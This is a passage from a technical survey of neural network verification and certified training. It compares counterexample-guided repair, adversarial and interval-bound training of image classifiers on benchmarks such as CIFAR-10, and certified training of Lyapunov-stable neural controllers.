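On ACAS Xu and MNIST, the early-exit verifier was usually faster even though it often needed more rounds. An optimal verifier has to keep searching after it finds a counterexample, to make sure no worse one exists, and this extra search takes longer than the rounds it saves. On ACAS Xu, the optimal verifier reached the three-hour limit in six of the 34 cases. These six are probably the 18 per cent of cases in which the early-exit verifier was counted as needing fewer rounds. If so, the optimal verifier needed fewer rounds in 27 of the 28 cases that both completed.

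Repair with the early-exit verifier succeeded in every ACAS Xu and MNIST case, while repair with the optimal verifier failed in two MNIST cases. With either verifier, repair succeeded in 90 per cent of the CollisionDetection cases and 92 per cent of the learned-index cases. Repairs failed because time ran out or because retraining could not correct the counterexamples already found. Boetius and colleagues saw no run that took exceptionally many rounds.

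Median accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between verifiers. The strange figure of 14.5 per cent in the SpecRepair paper appears again here, for an ACAS Xu network repaired with SpecRepair's own search. This time it was measured on a much larger set of points, so a misprint is less likely than it seemed. The scores had moved by only 0.16 on average, so the repair may have changed which of two nearly tied advisories the network chose across most of the input space. When Boetius and colleagues repaired this network with the early-exit verifier alone, it agreed with the original on 99.5 per cent of points.

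They also tested how much time is saved by searching with a falsifier first, as SpecRepair does, and using the early-exit verifier only afterwards. On MNIST, PGD found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier, and some of them were more severe. Using PGD first gave the fastest repair in 70 per cent of cases, while the verifier alone was fastest in 26 per cent. On ACAS Xu, PGD generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's own search found them about ten times faster than the verifier, but total time fell by a smaller factor because the search sometimes led to more rounds and sometimes left networks that took the verifier longer to check.

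### Why the endless loops did not appear

Boetius and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why the loop ends in practice even with early-exit verifiers. Their examples suggest that part of the reason is which counterexamples the verifier returns. The run on θ − x is endless only if the verifier keeps returning counterexamples that barely violate the property. If it picked at random among all inputs that violate the property, the distance from θ to 1 would halve on average in each round.

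Random choice alone would not end the loop, because θ would approach 1 without reaching it. But SpecRepair's retraining requires a margin of at least 0.0001, rather than zero, at every counterexample. With this margin, the random version ends after about ten rounds on average, and the halving example, which has bounded inputs and worst counterexamples, ends after 13. Even with the least helpful counterexamples possible, the loop ends within 10,000 rounds, because each correction raises θ by more than 0.0001.

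The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Suppose that, for every network the loop produces, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most L × r. Limiting the size of the weights ensures that such an L exists. If retraining achieves a margin of m at a counterexample, the property also holds at every input within m/L of it, so the next counterexample is further away. A bounded input set has room for only finitely many points that far apart. The loop therefore ends, even with an early-exit verifier, as long as retraining always achieves a margin of m at every listed point.

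In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Preciado (2026) proves a similar result for a loop that checks a finite grid of points and trains functions to show that a system's trajectories move closer together. Preciado warns that the limit on the number of rounds "can be enormous". With five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and m = 0.0001, the argument above allows up to 10²⁰ rounds, so it doesn't account for real repairs finishing within hours. The condition on retraining may also not hold, because gradient descent may fail to correct all the listed points, as it did in some of Boetius and colleagues' repairs.

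Preciado also describes a loop that can get stuck even when there are no real counterexamples. A verifier that checks only grid points must require an extra margin at those points to cover the inputs between them. If training requires a smaller margin, the candidate can satisfy the training requirement everywhere while the verifier keeps rejecting it. The training loss is then zero, so retraining changes nothing. To fix this, Preciado sets the training margin above the one the verifier currently requires. Retraining can then change the candidate, but this does not guarantee a proof, because it can also raise the margin the verifier requires.

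## Image classifiers: training on attacks, on bounds and on both

Researchers have compared training on counterexamples with training on certified bounds most thoroughly for image classifiers, where the specification is robustness to small pixel changes. The most successful recent methods combine both in a single loss.

### One property for every image

For an image x with correct class y and a limit ε, the property requires the network to score y highest on every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and image files usually store them at 256 levels, so ε = 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels and ε = 8/255 by up to eight. The violation is the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores y.

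The ACAS Xu networks have ten published properties, all known before training. A classifier has one property for every image it may meet. Researchers keep the test images out of training, so the network has to satisfy properties on which it has never trained. They therefore report results as percentages of the test images:

- Standard accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly when nobody changes the pixels.
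- Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried.
- Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer.

The share of images for which the property really holds lies somewhere between the certified and the attacked accuracy.

Splitting input regions, which helped ART on networks with five inputs, is of little use for image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving each value's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions. Verifiers for these classifiers usually split instead on whether a neuron is active or inactive.

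All three percentages depend on knowing the correct class, which nobody knows for a new image. For such an image, a certificate shows only that the network would give the same answer to all nearby images. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that wrong answers and images an attacker has already altered can also have such certificates. Limits on pixel changes also leave out attacks such as rotating the picture.

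### Training on attacks

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any allowed change can cause, averaged over the training images:

**minimise the average of max ℓ(x′, y), where x′ ranges over all images within ε of x.**

The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, ln(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), where z_y is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores zᵢ of the wrong classes. The loss approaches zero as z_y rises further above every zᵢ.

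Finding the exact maximum of the loss is as hard as verifying the network, so adversarial training uses the loss at a point that PGD finds, as DL2 does. This is counterexample-guided training, but it searches again at every step and discards the old points, whereas SpecRepair keeps a growing list. It also trains on points that the network still classifies correctly, which widens the margin there.

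Adversarial training protects well against known attacks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. With adversarial training at ε = 2/255, accuracy under attack was 72.41 per cent. Standard accuracy was 88.67 per cent, only slightly below the 91.27 per cent achieved with ordinary training.

The verifier could not prove the property for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, so the benchmark lists the certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier that could prove the property for a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. But the result was the same for all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, across three data sets, so the true figures are probably low.

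These failures do not mean that the networks are unsafe, but an attack can also fail on a network that is unsafe. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small network that reads handwritten digits. PGD took 200 steps from each of ten starting points and found no change that made the network misread a certain "eight". An exhaustive search found a change that made the network read it as a "two".

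Networks are hard to verify partly because some neurons can switch between active and inactive within the allowed changes to an image, and each of these neurons can add another case to check. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues estimated the share of such neurons by sampling 50 changed versions of an image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

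### Training on intervals

Gowal and colleagues trained on the other side of the inequality. They pass the allowed range of every pixel through the network with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each class score. They then build a worst-case set of scores, ẑ(ε), in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. The training loss is

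**L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),**

where z stands for the scores of the unchanged image and κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and the bound.

Cross-entropy rises with every wrong score and falls with the correct one, so ℓ(ẑ(ε), y) is never lower than the true worst loss. In the toy warning system, cross-entropy is ln(1 + eᵍ) for a gap g between "Ignore" and "Report". It is 3.77 at the counterexample v = 4, θ = 1, 6.38 at the true worst point, and 11.88 when computed from the interval bound. Gowal and colleagues tighten such bounds a little by bounding the differences between scores directly, the same step that reduced the toy bound on the gap from 11.875 to 8.875.

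Unlike ART's loss, cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but a proof doesn't require zero loss. If ℓ(ẑ(ε), y) falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), the sum inside the logarithm is below 1, so every wrong class scores less than the correct one even in the worst case. This proves the property for that image.

Interval training takes relatively little compute. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an older method based on tighter bounds.

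Interval training does not stabilize if it starts at the full ε. Gowal and colleagues start at ε = 0, where the intervals shrink to single points and the loss equals the ordinary loss. They then raise ε slowly to its target while lowering κ from 1 to 0.5. They found in tests that the gradual increase in ε was necessary.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why. In a linear network with random weights and one inner layer of 500 neurons, intervals are on average about 18 times wider than the true range of outputs. The excess grows exponentially with depth. At full ε, an untrained network would therefore start with a very large loss that has little to do with its real behaviour.

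With the gradual schedule, interval training beat the earlier methods, most of which used tighter bounds. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 21.78 to 32.04 per cent. The intervals became much tighter during training. On the same CIFAR-10 task, intervals alone certified 31.56 per cent of the test images, and a far slower exact solver raised this only to 32.04 per cent.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

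A tighter bound is often no better for training, even though it represents the network more accurately. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five kinds of bounds at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness separately, by how many images each bound could certify on an ordinarily trained network as ε increased. A higher value means a tighter bound.

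| Bound used for training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN (equivalent to DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Like the DeepPoly bounds in ART, the four alternatives all use linear expressions in some form. CROWN-IBP uses intervals in the inner layers and linear bounds only for the final scores. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other data sets. Intervals did best in five of the six combinations of data set and network, and CROWN-IBP did best in the sixth, by 0.7 points.

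If one bound is always tighter than another, it can certify any network that the looser bound can certify on the same set of images. The best possible network under the tighter bound is therefore at least as good, and a perfect training procedure would find it. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent must be failing to find it, and they propose two reasons.

Some bounds jump when a weight changes only slightly. Consider a network that takes an input x between −1 and 1 and returns ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is its only weight. When w is close to zero, the lowest possible output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with either zero or the line x + w, chosen by a rule of thumb. For w up to zero, it uses zero and also gets 1. Just above zero, it switches to x + w, and the bound drops to almost 0. The slope on either side of the jump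 doesn't reflect it, so gradient descent can't take it into account.

The other reason is that some bounds depend on the weights in very complicated ways. DeepZ's bounds don't jump as the weights change, but the slopes of its lines are fractions whose numerators and denominators both depend on the weights, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. If training shifts the first-layer weights by an amount δ, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, DeepZ's bounds can be ratios of polynomials in δ of degree up to 60,000. That is a worst-case limit, but it suggests that gradient descent can get stuck in many places.

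Every alternative in the table has at least one of these faults, which fits the explanation without proving it. Jovanović and colleagues ran a better test by adding jumps to intervals artificially. They widened the intervals before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. The sawtooth versions were always tighter than the fixed one but contained jumps. The results show that jumps can ruin training, but only when there are many of them. With one setting for the widening, the fixed version reached a certified accuracy of 73.4 per cent. A version with a few jumps reached 78.3 per cent because its bound was tighter. As the jumps became more frequent, accuracy fell to 68.0, then 24.9, and finally 11.3 per cent, about what a network scores on MNIST by always answering "one".

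Jovanović and colleagues tried many variants of the tighter bounds, but removing one fault tended to create another or make the bound looser, and no variant outperformed intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bounds unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens narrow dips. With this smoothing, training on tight bounds outperformed the best existing methods on the same network in many settings, as one would expect if the uneven loss had caused the tighter bounds' earlier poor results.

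The paradox applies mainly to large values of ε, the only ones Jovanović and colleagues tested. Gowal and colleagues had already found that an older method with tighter bounds beat intervals on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found a similar pattern when they varied how much weight CROWN-IBP keeps on its tighter bounds at the end of training. The best networks kept more of that weight at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255.

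### What intervals do to the weights

Jumps and sensitivity explain why tight bounds do badly, but not why loose ones do so well. Mao, Müller and colleagues argue that loose bounds do well because interval training changes the network until its intervals are no longer loose.

One measure of how tight interval bounds are is the width of the smallest box that contains all real outputs, divided by the width of the interval result. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the intervals are exact. In a two-layer linear network, the ratio is 1 only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that they never cancel.

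The toy warning system breaks this condition. The speed v raises the "Report" score through q1 and lowers it by the same amount through q2. When both neurons are active, the two effects cancel and the score is 1.5θ, which is 1.5 at θ = 1 regardless of speed. But for speeds between 4 and 5, intervals give a range from 0.5 to 2.5, because interval arithmetic bounds the two paths separately.

Avoiding all such cancellation severely restricts the network. Consider a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights. Its two layers combine into a matrix of 100 numbers, each positive or negative. If the intervals are exact, only 19 of those signs can be chosen freely, and they determine the other 81. Many useful functions need other combinations of signs, so a restricted network fits the data less well.

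Experiments with ReLU networks gave consistent results. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adversarial training gave a ratio of 0.001 and a standard accuracy of 81.2 per cent, while interval training gave a ratio of 0.803 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. At ε = 8/255, interval training raised the ratio to 0.977, but standard accuracy was only 42.2 per cent. Mao and colleagues also prove that interval training raises the ratio in linear networks, though only under several technical conditions. They have since had all their proofs checked by computer.

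Robustness does not require such tight intervals. COLT, which trains without intervals, had a ratio of 0.009 at 2/255 but reached a certified accuracy of 60.7 per cent, compared with 51.3 for interval training on the same network. At 8/255 interval training did better, with 31.0 per cent compared with 26.7 for COLT. Training on intervals over the whole region seems to restrict the weights more than necessary when ε is small.

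### Combining attacks and intervals

Since attacks underestimate the worst loss and intervals overestimate it, researchers looked for losses in between. SABR, the method introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies intervals to only a small part of the allowed region:

1. Run PGD to find a harmful image within ε of x.
2. Place a box of radius λε around it, where λ is between 0 and 1, moving the box inwards if it would stick out of the allowed region.
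3. Pass this box through the network with intervals and train on the worst-case loss:

**L_SABR = ℓ(ẑ over the small box, y).**

SABR is equivalent to adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box is a single point, and to interval training at λ = 1, where the box fills the whole region.

In the toy network, suppose λ is 0.2 and PGD finds the true worst point, v = 5, θ = 0.5. The box then covers speeds from 4 to 5 and directions from 0.5 to 0.9. Intervals bound the gap there by 7.475, which is closer to the true maximum of 6.375 than the bound of 11.875 for the whole region. But if PGD gets stuck at the harmless corner v = 0, θ = 0.5, as it did in the earlier example, the box around that corner gives a bound of only 1.475, far below the true maximum. SABR's loss is therefore an estimate, and a low value does not guarantee that the gap is small across the whole region.

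MTL-IBP combines the losses instead of the regions:

**L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP.**

MTL-IBP is adversarial training at α = 0 and interval training at α = 1. With α = 0.1, the toy network's loss is 6.93 if PGD finds the worst point, compared with a true worst loss of 6.38. If PGD gets stuck at the harmless corner, the loss is only 1.76, so this method gives no guarantee either. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss "expressive" if one parameter can move it all the way from the attack loss to the bound. The paper also describes CC-IBP, which averages the attacked and worst-case scores, then computes one loss from the average. Because cross-entropy is convex, this loss is never higher than that of MTL-IBP with the same α.

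TAPS, another combined method, uses intervals in the network's early layers and a PGD search in the later ones, so the overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

Intermediate values of the weights work best. As Mao and colleagues lowered λ from 1 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, standard and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached about 0.4. Below that, certified accuracy got worse. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied the weight α of the interval loss between 0.05 and 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α decreased, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A very small share of interval loss can therefore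 be enough to keep a network provable.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Papers used to compare new methods with published results for old ones, even when the verifiers, training schedules and amount of tuning differed. *CTBENCH* reran the main methods in one program with the same network and verifier, and tuned them more carefully. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results in per cent.

| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
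|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | ≈ 0 |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 | 72.42 | ≈ 0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | ≈ 0 |
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
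| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

At 2/255, the combined methods are clearly better than pure interval training. MTL-IBP gains more than 11 points of standard accuracy and more than 8 points of certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gains almost 6 points of standard accuracy, but certified accuracy barely changes. All but one of the methods that use bounds are within 0.3 points of each other in certified accuracy at this radius.

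The gap between attacked and certified accuracy is the share of images that remain undecided. For pure intervals at 2/255 it is 0.11 points, so the verifier settled almost every case, while for MTL-IBP it is 3.28 points.

Combined methods also rely much more on a powerful verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with published settings for 2/255 and checked them with CROWN bounds alone, without branch and bound. This certified 53.21 per cent of images for interval training, 50.09 for MTL-IBP and 46.29 for SABR, whereas in the table interval training is well behind both combined methods. Most of the combined methods' advantage in certified accuracy at 2/255 therefore depends on a long branch-and-bound search after training.

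*CTBENCH* compared networks trained with six certified training methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier could not certify any of the networks. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. These failures therefore seem to depend more on the images, or on something all six methods share, than on the differences between the methods' losses.

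### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of accuracies can mislead, because every method can trade some standard accuracy for more certified accuracy, or the reverse. If one method is tuned for certified accuracy and another for a balance, the comparison mostly reflects those choices. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other.

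For each method, they let an automatic search try 300 combinations of settings, including learning rates, the schedule for ε and the weights of the losses. To save time, the search used cheap bounds to estimate certified accuracy. Only the best networks went to α,β-CROWN for a full check. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these are points on the fronts that compare well with the *CTBENCH* results:

| Method | Standard, *CTBENCH* | Certified, *CTBENCH* | Standard, retuned | Certified, retuned |
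|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP gained the most, almost 9 points of standard accuracy and nearly 4 of certified accuracy, so much of its apparent weakness was due to poor tuning. One useful setting was the gradual shift from ordinary loss to bounds, which Gowal and colleagues had used and later researchers dropped. *CTBENCH* used a different verifier, which may explain some of the gain in certified accuracy but does not affect standard accuracy.

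No method was best in every setting. At 2/255, SABR was best for high standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, plain intervals and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified results among networks with higher standard accuracy, and the two combined methods did better where certified accuracy mattered more. All these differences were small. The newer losses have thus brought real progress for small input changes but very little for large ones.

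These figures are probably too high for all methods. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field, and this favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they chose settings on a separate part of the training data, the results were worse for every method at 2/255. If the networks in this rerun also trained on less data, that would explain some of the drop.

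Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 took 1,311 hours of computing time, and verifying the SABR networks took 1,585. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks were best. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of allowing ever more time for the last few proofs.

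### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Melis and colleagues changed the attack half of the combined loss. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a network adversarially and then uses it as a teacher for a second network with the same architecture. The second network, the student, trains on

**L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities for x ‖ student's probabilities for x_attack) + α · L_IBP.**

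The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training pushes the student's probabilities for the attacked image towards the teacher's probabilities for the original image. The interval part of the loss is the same as in MTL-IBP.

Melis and colleagues suggest that this helps because the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's score moves further above the others, so training keeps widening the gap. If the teacher assigns 90 per cent to "cat" and 5 per cent to "dog", the loss is lowest when the student's scores for the two differ by ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

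AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent and a standard accuracy of 79.21 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, the figures were 35.84 and 53.69 per cent. Both certified accuracies are higher than any in *CTBENCH*, but the comparison is imperfect because Melis and colleagues verified their networks with α,β-CROWN, while the *CTBENCH* figures come from another verifier.

AD-CERT's lead looks smaller against the networks retuned by Kaulen and colleagues, which were checked with the same verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT has about 0.5 points more certified accuracy than the retuned MTL-IBP network in the table, but about 0.7 points less standard accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, one retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures, with 40.61 per cent standard and 28.86 per cent certified accuracy against 40.06 and 28.19. AD-CERT might improve with as much tuning, so it is unclear from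 the two papers whether the teacher helps more than better settings would.

A controlled test gives somewhat better support for using a teacher, but it compares AD-CERT only with CC-DIST, which also uses one. CC-DIST trains the student to imitate the teacher's inner features instead of its final probabilities. With the same teacher, program and verifier at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20 per cent of images and CC-DIST 59.80 per cent. However, the test used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's own paper reports 64.60 per cent, so most of the difference could come from the choice of teacher and settings.

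### The price of a proof

In the *CTBENCH* figures, most of the loss in standard accuracy comes from making robustness provable, at both 2/255 and 8/255. At 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points compared with ordinary training, and switching from adversarial training to MTL-IBP, which makes proofs possible, lowers it by another 9.9. At 8/255, the two drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points.

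AD-CERT shows a similar loss of accuracy more directly, because the teacher and the student have the same architecture. The student's standard accuracy was 9.5 points lower than the teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. The teacher, which has no proofs, was also more accurate against the attacks that researchers can actually run, by 4.0 and 5.3 points.

Better tuning somewhat reduces the loss of accuracy for small changes. At 2/255, one of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks has a standard accuracy of 81.96 per cent, which is still more than 9 points below ordinary training. Its certified accuracy is 64.11 per cent, so more than a third of the test images have no proof of a correct answer.

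Since 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has risen from 50.02 per cent (Gowal and colleagues) to 65.08 per cent (AD-CERT). At 8/255 it has risen only from 32.04 to 35.84 per cent. SortNet, a different kind of network whose structure limits how much the output can change, does better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent and a standard accuracy of 54.84 per cent. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy is only 56.94 per cent.

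Certified training lowers standard accuracy even more on harder image sets. Gowal and colleagues trained a network at ε = 1/255 on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Its standard accuracy was 15.96 per cent, compared with 51.16 per cent for ordinary training, and its certified accuracy was 6.13 per cent. On the easier Tiny ImageNet at the same ε, the best retuned MTL-IBP network of 2026 has a standard accuracy of 39.75 per cent, compared with 47.96 per cent for ordinary training, and a certified accuracy of 30.67 per cent.

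## Stable controllers: counterexamples against certified bounds

A controller that has to bring a machine to rest needs a guarantee over a whole range of positions, angles and speeds, much as the ACAS Xu networks do, whereas a robustness property covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image. Researchers have tried training with counterexamples and training with certified bounds on this task, using controllers of the same size on the same simulated machines. Training with certified bounds did much better, although the bounds alone do not explain the whole difference.

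### A function that falls at every step

A machine's state at step t, xₜ, is the set of numbers that describe it, such as a pendulum's angle and turning speed. The controller, a small neural network, takes the state as input and outputs a force or torque u(xₜ). The known physics f then gives the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, u(xₜ)). The designers want the state to settle at a target, such as the pendulum standing upright.

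No proof can follow every trajectory for ever. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function V instead, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the theory in 1892. It works like a measure of energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Training has to find the controller and V together. Researchers choose a box B of states that matter to them and a threshold ρ, and S is the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. The property is that for every xₜ in S,

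**V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ lies in B,**

where κ is a small positive constant. Since V never rises, a state that starts in S stays in S. After t steps, V has shrunk to at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so the state approaches the target. The region of attraction consists of all the starting states that end at the target, and S is the part of it that has a proof. This is a stronger guarantee than a barrier certificate, which shows only that a system stays out of unsafe states.

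A network can satisfy the property trivially by making V so large that hardly any state has V(x) < ρ. Researchers therefore report the volume of S, which serves the same purpose as accuracy for a classifier.

Consider a system with one state variable, a position x that grows by half at every step without control. The controller can apply a push u of at most 1 in either direction, so xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + u. It uses u = −x when |x| ≤ 1 and a full push toward zero otherwise, and V(x) = x². From x = 1.8, the full push leads to 1.7, and V falls from 3.24 to 2.89. From x = 2.5, it leads to 2.75, and V rises. When |x| ≥ 2, no permitted push brings the position closer to zero, so no controller can achieve a region larger than −2 < x < 2.

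Now suppose the designers require V to fall everywhere in the box from −3 to 3. No controller can satisfy that rule, and a falsifier will always find counterexamples. Several earlier methods imposed exactly this kind of rule and then looked for the largest suitable region inside the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, restricted the rule to S. Their violation, slightly simplified, is

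**g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + the distance by which x′ leaves B},**

where x′ is the next state. In the example, with ρ = 9 and κ = 0.001, the violation at x = 2.5 is 1.32. With ρ = 3.9, the first term is −2.35 and there is no violation, because the state lies outside S. The change mattered in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor under the older rule, PGD always found counterexamples. Under the new rule, they obtained a network that a verifier could prove.

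### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues build V so that it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its weights are, which leaves only the decrease to train. Each round of their loop has three steps:

1. Use PGD to find the lowest value of V on the edge of the box, and set ρ to a fixed multiple of it.
2. Start from random states in the box, use PGD to find states with a large violation, and add them to a growing list.
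3. Train the controller and V on the whole list for several passes.

The box starts small and grows during training. The loss sums the violations on the list and adds two terms. The first enlarges S by penalising V wherever it exceeds ρ at states the researchers want S to contain. They take the first of these states from a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller designed for a linear approximation of the machine near its target. Once training has produced a reasonable region, they can choose states slightly outside it. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the networks' outputs change less steeply and the final proof easier.

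Earlier counterexample loops for this task called a slow exact solver in every round. Yang and colleagues found that counterexamples generated quickly with PGD were enough to guide training, so they needed the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only at the end. They can then use bisection to search for the largest ρ that the verifier can certify.

The networks are tiny. The quadrotor's controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons, yet the proof took 1.1 hours. The verifier has to bound the controller, the physics (which includes sines and cosines), and V at both the current and next states in one calculation over a six-dimensional box.

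A harder version of the quadrotor task took 8.9 hours. Here the controller receives only lidar distance readings, and a second network, the observer, estimates the state from them. This set-up is called output feedback. The property must hold for every combination of true state and estimation error, which gives eight variables, four for the state and four for the errors. Yang and colleagues were the first to prove stability for neural controllers of this kind.

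### Training on certified bounds

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that such proofs take so long because counterexample training doesn't account for how the verifier works. The training lowers the violation at individual states, but the verifier computes bounds over regions, and these bounds can stay loose, as they did in the toy warning system after its repair. Shi and colleagues call a network "verification-friendly" if a verifier can prove its properties quickly, which requires bounds that become tight without much splitting of the regions.

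Their method, CT-BaB, trains for this directly. It covers the box with small regions and minimises

**L = average over all regions of [max(0, ḡ + ε) + λ · max(0, g_PGD + ε)] + size term.**

Here ḡ is the certified bound on the violation in a region, g_PGD is the violation at the worst state that PGD finds there, and ε is a small safety margin. The bounds come from CROWN, with plain intervals for the hidden layers. The weight λ is only 0.0001.

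After every epoch, CT-BaB cuts in half each region whose bound is still positive. It tries a cut along every state variable and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, whereas ART estimates the best cut from slopes.

Bounds are hardest to tighten near the target. In the one-variable example, if the position is between 0 and 0.1, the next position is between 0 and 0.05. The next V is then at most 0.0025, while the current V may be as low as 0, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.0025 on the increase in V, even though V never rises there. Halving the region cuts this bound to a quarter in the half next to zero, but repeated halving never removes it. In the first version of the CT-BaB paper, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), the heaviest splitting occurred where at least one state variable was close to its target value. One practical remedy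 is to allow a tiny tolerance in the condition.

CT-BaB's size term also differs from that of Yang and colleagues. CT-BaB draws random states from the box and, if too few of them lie in S, penalises high values of V at those states. The desired share of states in S is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system. They set it between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and for a vehicle following a path, and to 0.1 for the other systems. Training starts from random weights, without an LQR solution.

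When training ends, CT-BaB passes its list of regions to the verifier α,β-CROWN, which would otherwise start from the whole box. Between 94.0 and 99.9993 per cent of these regions already have a proof, and the verifier splits the rest further.

### Results

The table compares the networks of Yang and colleagues with those of CT-BaB. The number of variables includes estimation errors when the controller cannot measure the full state.

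| System | Variables | Yang: proof | Yang: region | CT-BaB: proof from the whole box | CT-BaB: proof with regions handed over | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 239.04 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 505.4 |
| Path following, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 18.27 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 20.79 |
| Pendulum, only angle visible | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 12.23 |
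| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 3.29 | 144 s | 49 s | 54.39 |
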